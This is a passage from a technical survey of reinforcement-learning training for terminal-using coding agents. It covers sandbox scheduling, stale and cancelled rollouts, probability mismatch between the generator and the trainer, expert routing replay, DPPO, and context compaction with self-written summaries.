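The update formulas assume that each reward reflects the agent's work and that the trainer uses the probability with which the model generated each token. Both assumptions often fail. Sandboxes crash or run slowly. The program that generates text and the program that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even when both use the same weights. If such errors build up, the reward can fall sharply and never recover, which researchers call a collapse.

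### One training step

A training step in T1 starts with requests for sandboxes. Yang and colleagues create about six per second to stay within their provider's quota, so 560 sandboxes take about a minute and a half. Several inference replicas, which are copies of the model that only generate text, then run the rollouts in parallel. The agent has up to an hour for each task, and the verifier has another 15 minutes. Once a rollout has its reward, the scheduler explicitly deletes the sandbox, because sandboxes left for automatic deletion can pile up until the quota runs out. The trainer then updates the critic and the policy, generation pauses briefly, and every replica receives the new weights.

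Demand for sandboxes comes in bursts. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that supplies sandboxes for training at Amazon. In two weeks, the service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 runs on software repair. One set of runs requested 1.8 sandboxes per second on average, but 132 in a single second when two runs started together. Cancelled requests could also leave unused sandboxes running, because a sandbox could start after the program that requested it had given up. In one stress test, running sandboxes outnumbered agents by at least 4,181 at the peak. The service now spaces out its requests and deletes sandboxes that start after they are no longer needed.

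A sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model to generate the next action. In the rollouts Yan and colleagues sampled, this waiting took up 74% to 91% of a sandbox's lifetime. Idle sandboxes still occupied memory and processor cores, because their files and running programs had to be kept for the next command. Faster text generation therefore also reduces how long each sandbox occupies these resources.

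### Training on slightly old data

If generation and training took turns, one set of processors would always be idle. T1 and TMax use asynchronous training instead, in which the trainer updates the model on one batch of rollouts while the replicas generate another. Suppose *n* of *G* processors generate text and the others train. Yang and colleagues estimate the time per step as:

$$T_{\text{step}}=\max\left(\frac{R}{n},\ \frac{C}{G-n}\right)$$

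*R* and *C* stand for the total work of generation and training. The step is shortest when both jobs take equally long. In an earlier configuration of T1, going from one replica to three cut generation time to about a third, from 58.9 minutes to 19.6, and shortened the whole step from about 60 minutes to about 23. The change redistributed the existing processors and needed no extra hardware.

Each step in the final run took about 57 minutes, with about 41 minutes of training and 16 of generation. If training and generation had overlapped completely, the formula would give 41 minutes. The reported 57 is the sum of the two times, so either the overlap saved little in that run or the figures don't measure quite the same things.

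Overlap also makes the data stale, because an older version of the model generated it. In T1, each batch is exactly one update old, since all replicas switch to the new weights together and no rollout mixes two versions. PPO's probability ratio corrects for a difference this small. In TMax, Ivison and colleagues let rollouts lag by up to four updates.

It is unknown how stale data can be before it destabilizes a terminal agent's training. Yang and colleagues cite experiments on mathematics in which GRPO collapsed when the data was eight updates old. They have not yet repeated the experiments on terminal tasks, where rollouts take longer and so are more likely to become stale.

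### What happens to slow rollouts

A few rollouts take much longer than the others. *Heddle* (2026) found that the slowest rollout in agent training took more than four times as long as the median. Waiting for the slowest rollouts would leave most of the machines idle, so T1 starts 560 rollouts and keeps only the first 512 to finish.

Cancelling rollouts saves time but changes which tasks the model learns from. Suppose 56 of the 560 rollouts, or 10%, are on the hardest tasks, and 36 of the 48 cancelled rollouts are among them. Only 20 of the remaining 512 rollouts, or about 4%, are then on the hardest tasks. Shuffling the tasks beforehand doesn't help, because the rollouts are cancelled afterwards.

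Losing cancelled rollouts is a particular problem for T1, which uses partial credit so that the model can learn from tasks it cannot finish. A cancelled rollout never reaches the verifier, so it earns no credit. Yang and colleagues note that many of T1's remaining benchmark failures are on the same kind of task, with hundreds of turns and timeouts. This is consistent with cancellation having held the model back, but those tasks might have been too hard for it anyway.

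Discarding old data can have a similar effect. In mathematics experiments, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that rollouts on harder problems tended to be staler, so a rule that rejects the stalest rollouts removes hard problems first. Training with such a rule reached a higher reward late in the run than training without stale data, but the paper suggests that part of this increase came from easier problems. A rising reward curve can therefore mislead when the trainer discards rollouts by age or speed.

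The bias is strongest at the start of an asynchronous run, when only short rollouts have finished. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) addresses this by generating several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, which gives long ones time to finish.

Training systems can also pause slow rollouts instead of cancelling them. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a system that stops unfinished generations once it has enough complete ones for a batch, then continues them later. To resume, a terminal agent also needs its machine in the same state as when it paused. The system in *InfiX-V1* (2026) suspends a rollout between interactions, saves both the sandbox and the agent's state, and pauses the task's time limit. It resumes the rollout after the update.

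A resumed rollout contains tokens from at least two versions of the model, so the trainer has to correct for different amounts of staleness within one attempt. Yang and colleagues are working on resumable rollouts for T1 but don't yet know whether they improve the final model. For hour-long tasks, resuming seems better than cancelling, because cancelling throws away the rollouts that have used the most compute.

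### Two programs, two probabilities

Even fresh rollouts can have the wrong probabilities, because one program generates the text as fast as possible and another computes the gradients. The two programs perform the same additions in different orders and round after each one, so their results can differ. If numbers are limited to three digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101.

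The size of the resulting error becomes clear when the logarithm of the PPO ratio is split into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{new}}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{new}}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The superscripts show which program computed the probability, and the subscripts show which version of the model it used. The first part measures how much training has changed the model, which is what PPO is meant to limit. The second part measures the training-inference mismatch, which is the difference between the probabilities the two programs compute for the same version of the model.

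Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.10, and the training program gives it 0.07 with the same weights. The ratio of the new probability to the old is then 0.7 before any update. If the token's advantage is negative, PPO with a clip of 0.2 leaves the token out of the update, just as it would if training had already lowered the token's probability enough.

T1's trainer avoids this error by recomputing the old probability itself, so both probabilities in the ratio come from the same program. This works only if the trainer receives the exact tokens the model generated and runs them through the same parts of the network that produced them, but neither condition holds in a long terminal task without special care.

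### Keeping the original tokens

Most harnesses store the model's messages as text and convert the whole history back into tokens before each turn. The new tokens can differ from the ones the model generated because several token sequences can spell the same text. For example, the model might have generated `zgrep` as `z` followed by `grep`, while the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) always produces `zg` followed by `rep`. The trainer would then adjust the probabilities of two tokens that the model never chose.

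Harnesses can also change the text. Some prompt templates remove the reasoning from earlier turns, and rewriting a command in a standard format can change its spacing. A small change on turn 3 alters the context for every later token in the attempt, which affects their probabilities.

Token-in-token-out prevents most of this by passing the original token IDs from the generating program to the trainer. In T1, a program checks after each turn whether the stored sequence exactly matches the beginning of the next prompt. If so, it appends only the new tokens, mainly the terminal's output, with a mask of zero. If the two differ by a few tokens at the edges, it looks for a match after trimming the edges. If the text is the same but the tokens differ, it keeps the model's original tokens and takes only the new output from the re-encoded prompt.

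In 1,402 training samples from T1, Yang and colleagues found no altered tokens among those that count toward the loss. The context sometimes differed, though. When the harness had re-encoded an earlier message, the model read the re-encoded version on later turns, while the trainer used the original. This affected 2.6% of tokens in the audited run. Avoiding it would require a harness that stores tokens instead of text.

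### Replaying the choice of experts

T1 is a mixture-of-experts model. In each of 48 layers, a component called the router picks eight of 256 small networks, called experts, to process each token. This reduces the computation needed to run a large model, because most of its parameters are inactive for any one token.

Expert routing also makes rounding errors more harmful. Suppose the eighth-ranked expert has a score of 2.314 and the ninth a score of 2.313. A difference of 0.002 between the score computed during generation and the one computed by the trainer can reverse their order, so the trainer uses an expert that had no part in generating the token. In a model without experts, an equally small error would normally change the output only slightly.

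Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routers choose different experts in training and inference. They had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same tokens through the training program. About 10% of the routers' selections differed. Because each token passes through many layers, 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

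Their solution, called rollout routing replay, records the experts chosen during generation and makes the trainer use the same ones. If *S* is the recorded set of experts for a token in one layer, the trainer gives expert *e* in that set the weight:

$$g_e=\frac{\exp(s_e)}{\sum_{e'\in S}\exp(s_{e'})}$$

The choice of experts is fixed, but the scores *s<sub>e</sub>* come from the current model, so training can still change how much each recorded expert contributes. An earlier form of replay reuses the choices the trainer made when it recomputed the old probabilities. According to *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), that form handles changes between versions of the model but not differences between the two programs.

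Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train a fine-tuned version of the Qwen model on mathematics, making one update per batch. Training without replay collapsed at step 60, with a best average score of 62.2, while training with replay ran for all 180 steps and reached 71.8. After 60 steps without replay, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two on over 10% of tokens, compared with fewer than one token in 10,000 with replay.

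They also tested replay on software repair, which is much closer to terminal work because the agent acts over many turns. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 90 steps and scored 31.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, while GRPO with replay stayed stable and scored 38.6%. These appear to be single runs, so the 6.8-point difference is uncertain, but the collapse is consistent with the mathematics results.

Replay takes little memory or time. T1 stores eight expert numbers for each of 48 layers, at four bytes each. That comes to 1,536 bytes per token, or about 48 megabytes for a rollout of 33,000 tokens. Ma and colleagues found that replay slowed the whole training step by 3.45%.

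Together, token-in-token-out and routing replay reduced T1's average gap in log-probability from 0.021 to 0.013, so the two programs' probabilities typically differed by about 1.3% instead of 2.1%. The gap cannot reach zero because it includes one update of real learning and the two programs still round differently. Yang and colleagues do not report the effect of each method separately, or how T1 would have scored without them. An average can also hide rare, large disagreements like those that accompanied the collapses in the mathematics runs.

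Recorded routing choices become less suitable as the model changes. *PR2* (2026) identifies this as a major weakness of routing replay and bounds the resulting gradient error. This should affect T1 little, because its delay is only one update, but it might have more effect on a system that resumes paused rollouts after several updates.

### Changing the update rule

Some remedies accept that the probabilities will differ and limit the damage. TMax uses divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), from Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. PPO limits how much a token's probability changes in relative terms, while the version of DPPO in TMax limits the absolute change. Each token's contribution to the update is multiplied by a mask:

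$$M_j=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_j(\rho_j-1)>0 \ \text{ and } \ |\pi_j-\mu_j|>\delta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *μ<sub>j</sub>* is the token's probability in the generating program, *π<sub>j</sub>* is its probability in the trainer, and *ρ<sub>j</sub>* is the ratio *π<sub>j</sub>*/*μ<sub>j</sub>*. The first condition is true when the update would push the probability further from its original value. DPPO never blocks an update that would bring the two probabilities closer.

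The next table compares the rules on two examples from Qi and colleagues, using a clip of 0.2 for PPO and TMax's threshold of 0.1 for DPPO. It assumes that the update would move each probability further in the direction it has already changed.

| Probability when generated | Probability in the trainer | Ratio | Absolute change | PPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | blocks | allows |
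| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | allows | blocks |

PPO blocks the first change even though the token remains rare, and allows the second even though it makes other tokens 20 times as likely as before. Mismatch makes this worse because the ratio is especially noisy for rare tokens, so rounding errors can determine which rare tokens the model learns from.

To find out what causes collapse, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. A model trained with a stable method should eventually solve all of them. Methods with no limit on the update collapsed, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. One unstable method became stable when they blocked only the updates with a negative advantage on tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which were no more than 0.5% of all updates. The likely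 reason is that strongly penalizing a token to which the model assigns high probability damages what it has already learned.

These experiments also cast doubt on T1's choice to recompute the old probabilities. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 in the generating program and 0.07 in the trainer, and an update has lowered the trainer's value to 0.06. PPO would allow a further decrease if it divided this by the recomputed 0.07, which gives a ratio of 0.86, but not if it divided by the original 0.10, which gives 0.60. In Qi and colleagues' tests, methods that used recomputed probabilities as the reference collapsed, including a version of DPPO in which nothing else was changed.

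T1 nevertheless trained for 110 updates without collapsing, perhaps because its mismatch was smaller or because the run was too short for the problem to appear. Using the original probabilities would also avoid the recomputation, which Qi and colleagues estimate takes about a quarter of the training compute.

Truncated importance sampling keeps the recomputed probabilities but gives each token a weight to correct for the mismatch:

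$$w_j=\min\left(\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}},\,C\right)$$

If the generating program produces a token twice as often as the trainer's probabilities imply, the token gets half the weight in the update. Capping the weight at *C*, often 2, keeps a rare token from dominating the update.

The evidence for truncation is mixed. In Ma and colleagues' mathematics experiment, it delayed the collapse from step 60 to step 105 and raised the best average score from 62.2 to 66.2. Adding it to routing replay lowered the score from 71.8 to 70.1, so it seems to add little where routing replay is available. Qi and colleagues found that truncation made training collapse earlier, possibly because it mostly reduces the weight of rare tokens, which the model needs to explore. The two teams used different models and update rules, so their results don't directly contradict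 each other.

Greater numerical precision reduces the mismatch itself. A language model's output layer computes a score for each possible next token, and these scores determine the probabilities. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a score by about 0.06 and the token's odds by about 6%. A 32-bit output layer makes this error negligible.

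For Qwen 3.5 9B on terminal tasks, Ivison and colleagues found that a 32-bit output layer greatly reduced the largest disagreements between the two programs. The older Qwen 3 8B had no such spikes even with a 16-bit layer, so the benefit depends on the model. Measuring the mismatch for the first hundred updates takes little compute and shows whether a model needs the 32-bit layer.

The evidence from terminal tasks is much thinner than the evidence from mathematics.

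| Method | Evidence from terminal tasks | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token-in-token-out | smaller probability gap in T1, together with replay | none reported here |
| Routing replay | smaller probability gap in T1, together with token-in-token-out | mathematics and software repair |
| DPPO | more stable than GRPO in TMax's pilot runs | mathematics, general reasoning and chat |
| Truncated importance sampling | not tested in T1 or TMax | mathematics, with mixed results |
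| 32-bit output layer | fewer large disagreements in TMax | not compared here |

### Sandbox faults and collapse

Ivison and colleagues found that TMax runs often collapsed after 300 updates. They made training more stable with a 32-bit output layer, larger groups and better sandboxes. To their surprise, reducing sandbox noise could make the difference between a collapse at 300 updates and smooth training to 1,000. They don't report a controlled comparison, so the size of this effect is unknown.

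Suppose all 32 attempts in a group solve a task, but one sandbox crashes before the verifier finishes, so that attempt gets a reward of 0. Without the crash, every reward would be the same and the trainer would discard the group. With it, the average reward is 0.97 and the crashed attempt has an advantage of −0.97, so the update makes a series of correct commands less likely. Since the model now solves this task reliably, it probably assigns those commands high probability, and Qi and colleagues traced training instability to penalising likely tokens. As the model improves, more groups would consist entirely of successes if not for such faults, so the damage could grow late in a run.

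A trainer can limit this damage by leaving out rollouts that failed for technical reasons. *ClawGym II* (2026) excludes rollouts with explicit sandbox failures, such as connection errors, from both the advantage calculation and the update. The Solar Open 2 team also records why each unsuccessful rollout failed and excludes those with a broken environment. If long rollouts run into more faults, however, excluding the faulty ones brings back the bias against long tasks. Restarting them would avoid that but would take more computing time.

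Timeouts are harder to classify. An agent may run out of time because it chose a poor approach or because a package took ten minutes to install on an overloaded machine. Excluding all timeouts would remove the penalty for wasting time, but counting them all as failures would penalize some sensible attempts.

Some faults produce no error. Yan and colleagues ran the correct solutions to 500 software-repair tasks under different conditions. The verdict changed for 15 tasks, 11 of them when the sandbox had no access to the outside network. An early version of their software could also report a failed command as successful, and the records don't show how often it did. To catch such problems, they now use the training run's settings to check beforehand that each task's reference solution passes and an empty solution fails.

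Some faults do not harm learning. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) deliberately included missing packages, commands that fail temporarily and shortened output in its training data, so that the model would learn to keep investigating. An agent can notice a failed command and work around it during the task, but it can do nothing about a sandbox that crashes after the work is finished.

Long runs also stop for reasons unrelated to the model. Most of the failures Yang and colleagues saw were machines waiting indefinitely for one that had stopped responding. If each step takes an hour, a fault with a 1% chance per hour has a 67% chance of occurring at least once in 110 steps. Short time limits don't fully solve the problem, because healthy machines can also be slow. One processor spent more than 30 minutes compiling code while the others waited. T1's system therefore waits ten minutes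 before starting regular checks on a new replica, and replaces unresponsive replicas when it next publishes weights.

A training run can peak before it ends. *TMax 8B*, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), comes from update 300 of a 500-update run because that checkpoint did best on Terminal-Bench Lite. The last 200 updates brought no improvement on that test, though this doesn't prove that the run collapsed. The run used groups of 8, the size that had been less stable in TMax's early experiments.

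### What the sandboxes cost

Ivison and colleagues estimate that the sandboxes for one training run of a 9-billion-parameter model cost $3,150, based on average running times and the list prices of Daytona, a commercial provider. That is about 2.5 cents for each of the 128,000 attempts that reach the update, or closer to 1.3 cents per attempt if the estimate also covers the groups that the trainer discards.

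The figure excludes the GPUs. TMax used eight machines with H100 GPUs, six for generation and two for training, and a run usually took one to two days. If each machine had eight GPUs, as is typical, and each GPU cost $2 an hour, the GPUs would add about $3,000 to $6,000 per run. The sandboxes would then account for roughly a third to half of the total. The estimate also excludes the cost of generating and repairing the tasks, testing the checkpoints, and running the experiments that failed.

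Because of the price, Ivison and colleagues did most of their development on their own machines, which led to more timeouts and some containers that didn't work at all. They had to leave out 510 of TerminalTraj's 5,648 tasks, nearly all because a basic utility in the image was incompatible with their harness. A single collapsed run wastes one or two days on all eight machines, so a team that expects to train many models may save money overall by paying for more reliable sandboxes.

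## Context limits and summaries on long tasks

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A terminal agent's window has to hold the instruction, the agent's reasoning and commands, and all the terminal's output. When an attempt outgrows the window, it must either end or continue with part of its history missing.

### How a long attempt fills the window

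At the 900 or so tokens per turn of TMax attempts, and with a prompt of 3,000 tokens, 200 turns would come to:

$$3{,}000+200\times 900=183{,}000\ \text{tokens}$$

T1's training allowed 84,000 tokens, which this attempt would fill after 90 turns. A careless command can fill that space much faster. Printing an 8,000-line log, at ten tokens per line, adds 80,000 tokens in one turn.

Training with a larger context window takes more memory. For every position in a rollout, T1's trainer computes a score for each of 248,320 possible next tokens. At four bytes per score, 84,000 positions need about 83 GB, most of the memory of one of T1's processors, and the 200-turn attempt would need more than twice as much. The trainer therefore has to divide each rollout among several processors.

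Long histories can also be harder to use. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the information worth keeping may be much shorter than the text containing it, and that the model has to find it again each time it acts.

### Ways to save space

The simplest way to stay within the context limit is to truncate long outputs, for example by keeping only the beginning and end. This may remove an error message, but the agent can often run the command again with a filter such as `grep` to find it. Truncation helps little when an attempt consists of many short turns.

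A harness can also drop the oldest turns. In the login-server task, this might remove the turn in which the agent discovered the archives. The agent could then count the failed logins again, using only the current log, and replace a correct report with a wrong one. *ECHO: Prune to Act, Trace to Learn* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method, unrelated to Shrivastava and colleagues' ECHO. It keeps the latest three turns and up to eight older ones that the model selects. On search tasks, this allows up to 192,000 tokens of interaction with a 32,000-token context window.

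Terminal agents can write notes to a file and read them later. The notes take up almost no context until the agent opens them, but the agent has to remember that they exist. MemGPT, a system from 2023, similarly moves information between a limited context and external storage.

Compaction replaces most of the history with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. If the summary is bad, the agent can lose track of what it did, why, and what failed, even though its finished work is still in files on the machine.

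A separate model can also write the summaries. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, trained one by hiding parts of old histories and rewarding summaries from which another model could reconstruct the hidden parts. On SWE-bench Verified, using the trained model's summaries cut the estimated cost of running the agent by about 75% compared with keeping the full history, but lowered the score by 0.04.

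### Summaries as actions

When the agent writes its own summaries, they become part of what reinforcement learning can train. With *q* for the request to summarise and *m* for the summary, compaction at turn *t* works like this:

$$m\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t,q),\qquad \tilde h_t=(\text{task},\,m,\,\text{last }k\text{ turns}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde h_t)$$

The agent chooses its next command based on the shortened history $\tilde h_t$, so a file name missing from the summary can cause an attempt to fail many turns later. The policy assigns a probability to a summary just as it does to a command, so the policy gradient can make a summary more likely if the attempt that contains it earns more reward than expected.

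In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how much summaries matter by changing only the model that wrote them for the agent, GLM-4.7-Flash. The agent solved 50.5% of 200 software-repair tasks with its own summaries, 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B and 49.0% with summaries by an older Qwen model. The best and worst results differ by 13 tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

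CompactionRL uses PPO to train an agent to act and to write its own summaries. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 with compaction, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 13.5% before training and 20.2% after. When the summary tokens were masked, so that the model learned only its other actions from the reward, it scored 12.4%. The larger GLM-4.5-Air went from 21.3% to 26.2%, or to 21.7% with the summaries masked. On these tasks, the models apparently needed to learn to write summaries as well as practice working from them. Z.AI used CompactionRL in training its 750-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2.

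### How a split rollout is stored

Compaction rewrites the beginning of the context, so the trainer cannot store the attempt as one continuous sequence. It has to start a new segment each time the earlier text changes.

The table splits the 200-turn attempt this way, assuming an 84,000-token window, 1,000-token summaries, and compaction when fewer than 10,000 tokens remain. Each compaction keeps the last two turns unchanged, as in CompactionRL.

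| Segment | Context at the start | What the model writes | Tokens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | task | turns 1–79 | 74,100 |
| 2 | segment 1 and a request to summarise | first summary | about 75,100 |
| 3 | task, first summary, turns 78–79 | turns 80–155 | 74,200 |
| 4 | segment 3 and a request to summarise | second summary | about 75,200 |
| 5 | task, second summary, turns 154–155 | turns 156–200 | 46,300 |

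Each token the model wrote should count toward the loss once. The first summary therefore has a mask of one in segment 2 and zero in segment 3, where it is only context.

The verifier runs after turn 200, and every segment receives the same final reward. With a group baseline, all segments can share the attempt's advantage. T1 copies the reward to the end of every segment. Its critic uses *λ* = 1, so the distance to the end of the attempt makes no difference.

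If *λ* is below 1, distance matters. A reward at the end of segment 1 would make it look as if the attempt had ended on turn 79. Li, Hou and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the advantage computed within segment *s*:

$$\hat A_{s,i}=(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\,A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$$

*N<sub>>s</sub>* is the number of trained tokens in later segments. With *γ* = 1, *λ* = 0.9999 and 10,000 later tokens, the factor is 0.37. The correction is approximate because it also shrinks the credit for changes in the critic's prediction within the segment, which an exact calculation would not do. Without the correction, GLM-4.5-Air scored 22.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 instead of 26.2%.

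CompactionRL also gives every trained token equal weight when averaging the loss. If every segment had equal weight, a 1,000-token summary would count as much as 79 turns of commands, and attempts with more summaries would count more overall. Without equal token weighting, GLM-4.5-Air did no better on Terminal-Bench 2.0 than before training.

### T1's failed summaries

A summary has to fit in the same context window as the history it replaces. For example, if a harness waits until 80,000 of the window's 84,000 tokens are full and then requests a summary of up to 8,000 tokens, the request cannot fit.

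In one of T1's training runs, Yang and colleagues had this kind of mismatch between the context budget and the requested summary length, which caused 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary to fail. The harness then used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents repeated finished work, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more rollouts ran out of time.

The run kept producing rollouts and rewards without crashing. The trainer could still compute correct updates from these rollouts, but the model learned from them to cope with a memory fault that the developers could have fixed.

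A developer could not have identified the cause from the turn count alone. More turns can mean useful work, as they probably did in T1's final run, but they can also mean that the reward encourages repetition or that the agent has lost the record of what it did. To recognise lost memory, a developer has to compare the agent's context before and after compaction and check whether the agent then repeated earlier commands. Counting failed summaries would also have exposed this fault directly.

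T1's final training run probably gave the model little practice with summaries. The average rollout reached about 18,000 tokens, far below the limit of 84,000. Yang and colleagues report that rollouts close to their time limit were often undergoing compaction while text generation was slow. Since T1's trainer cancels the slowest rollouts, it may have discarded many of those that contained summaries.

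### Composer 2

The software company Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2 to summarise its own work. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model is based on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, and was trained in the harness that customers use. When the context reaches a fixed length, the harness prompts the model for a summary. The model can reason about what to keep before writing it, then continues with the summary and a record of its plan and remaining tasks. The final reward applies to every token the model wrote, including the summaries.

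In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush compared these summaries with those from a carefully written prompt. The prompt was thousands of tokens long and produced compacted contexts averaging more than 5,000 tokens. Composer needed little more than a request to summarise the conversation, and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. On Cursor's own benchmark, self-summarisation halved the error caused by compaction, whether compaction began at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens.

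In one Terminal-Bench task, an early version of Composer had to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. It succeeded after 170 turns, at one point summarizing more than 100,000 tokens in about 1,000. The summary listed the files it had changed and the errors it had fixed, noted that the game still produced no image, and included suggestions for where to look next. This is one example of a useful summary, and it doesn't show how often the method works.

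Cursor also penalises effort, in a way that suits long tasks better than a fixed cost per turn:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here *x* combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. The penalty grows with *x* at a rate proportional to (1 + *kx*)<sup>−*q*</sup>, so an extra turn adds less penalty late in a long attempt than in a short one.

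Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's harness, but this score reflects its whole training process, not just its training to summarize. The comparison with prompted summaries supports training the model to summarize, but it does not test whether a longer context window would have worked as well.

OpenAI has published less about its method. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction, and reports that it sometimes worked for more than 24 hours. The model scored 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 52.8% for GPT-5.1-Codex. The newer model also used a higher reasoning setting, so the gain cannot be attributed to compaction.

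### Rewarding the summary directly

A final reward is a weak signal for learning to summarise. If an attempt fails, the summary may have omitted something important, or the agent may have made a bad decision despite a good summary. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *SuffiCE* that models that start as poor summarisers have particular trouble learning from this reward alone.

Their method has the agent write a summary but continue for a few turns with the full history. The trainer then calculates how probable those same turns would have been with the summary instead:

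$$R_{\text{summary}}=\log\pi_\theta(\sigma\mid\tilde h_t)-\log\pi_\theta(\sigma\mid h_t)$$

Here *σ* is the next few turns, and the log-probabilities are averaged over the tokens the model wrote in those turns. Suppose the agent's next step in the login-server task is to search the archives, and its tokens have an average probability of 0.5 given the full history. If a summary omits the archives and the probability falls to 0.1, the summary gets a reward of about −1.6. If a summary mentions them and the probability is 0.45, the reward is about −0.1. The trainer can compare summaries this way even when every attempt at the task fails.

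A summary that copied the whole history would score zero, the best possible score, so Xue and colleagues also penalise summaries above a set length. Their method scored 2.6 to 7.3 points higher than GRPO with compaction in three simulated environments for household tasks, shopping and science experiments, none of which is a terminal. It added 5.7% to the time per training step.

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) uses a similar reward and also trains the agent's later actions to resemble what it would have done with the full history. On SWE-bench Verified, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 46.8% after training with only the final reward, 47.9% with the summary reward added, 47.1% with the training of later actions added instead, and 51.1% with both. The two additions may work better together, but the differences are small enough that more training runs would be needed to be sure.

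### Summaries compared with a longer window

Training with compaction lets an agent attempt longer tasks, so a fair test of compaction also needs a comparison with an agent trained with a longer context window and no summaries. CompactionRL and RECAP both include this comparison.

| Model and test | With summaries, before training | Trained with a longer window | Trained with summaries, final reward only | Trained with RECAP |
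|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3% | 22.1% | 26.2% | not tested |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks | 59.8% | 64.0% | 66.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SWE-bench Verified | 45.8% | 55.5% | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 40.7% | 63.8% | 58.2% | 62.8% |

Summaries did better than the longer window in the GLM experiments but worse in the Qwen experiments. Part of the difference may come from how much text the agents could use in total. The Qwen agents could use about 128,000 tokens with either method, while GLM-4.5-Air could use about 320,000 with summaries but only 160,000 with the longer window. GLM-4.5-Air is also a much larger model and may write better summaries.

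These results therefore don't fully separate the gain from summaries from the gain from longer attempts. For attempts of equal total length, the evidence favours keeping the full history if the hardware allows it. Compaction is more useful for attempts that would not otherwise fit. Training should also match how the agent will be used, since the Qwen model trained with a 128,000-token window did considerably worse when a shorter window forced it to summarise.

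Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, nevertheless found signs that summaries can help even when the full history fits. Their agent chooses when to summarize its history, for example once it has found the cause of a bug and no longer needs its failed searches. The untrained model rarely did this, even when prompted, so reinforcement learning would have had little to reinforce. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers therefore had a stronger model correct the agent's choices during rollouts, then fine-tuned the agent on 1,052 of the corrected rollouts.

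The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 30.4% to 32.2% after fine-tuning and to 39.6% after reinforcement learning, with a 256,000-token window that never filled up. No agent had the same training without compaction, so much of this gain could have come from ordinary practice at software repair. In a separate test, the trained agent solved fewer tasks when the harness discarded its summaries and kept the full history. This suggests compaction itself helped, although an agent trained on short histories may also do worse with a long one.

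SuffiCE and RECAP both reward a summary for preserving the way the agent behaves with the full history. If old text can distract the agent, that behaviour is not always worth preserving, since it could include a tendency to keep pursuing a failed idea. Both also use the task's final reward, which can counteract this tendency, but only if some attempts do better after abandoning the idea.

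## What imitation and reinforcement learning each contribute

The agent in *AutoCompact* learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Many terminal agents go through both stages, and a final score doesn't show how much each one added. But some developers stop after imitation, others skip it, and a few publish scores from before, between and after the two stages, so their results help separate the two contributions.

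### How far imitation goes alone

Pi and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on about 490,000 rollouts generated by DeepSeek-V3.2 and used no reinforcement learning. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, reached nearly the same scores with a fifth as many rollouts. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, came close to those scores with 15,300 rollouts on their Terminal-Lego tasks. The table gives scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

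| Fine-tuned model | Rollouts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 490,000 | 2.5% | 13.0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-14B | 490,000 | 4.0% | 20.2% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | 490,000 | 3.4% | 27.4% |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | 100,000 | 7.5% | 26.2% |
| Terminal-Lego, Qwen3-32B | 15,300 | about 3.5% | 24.3% |

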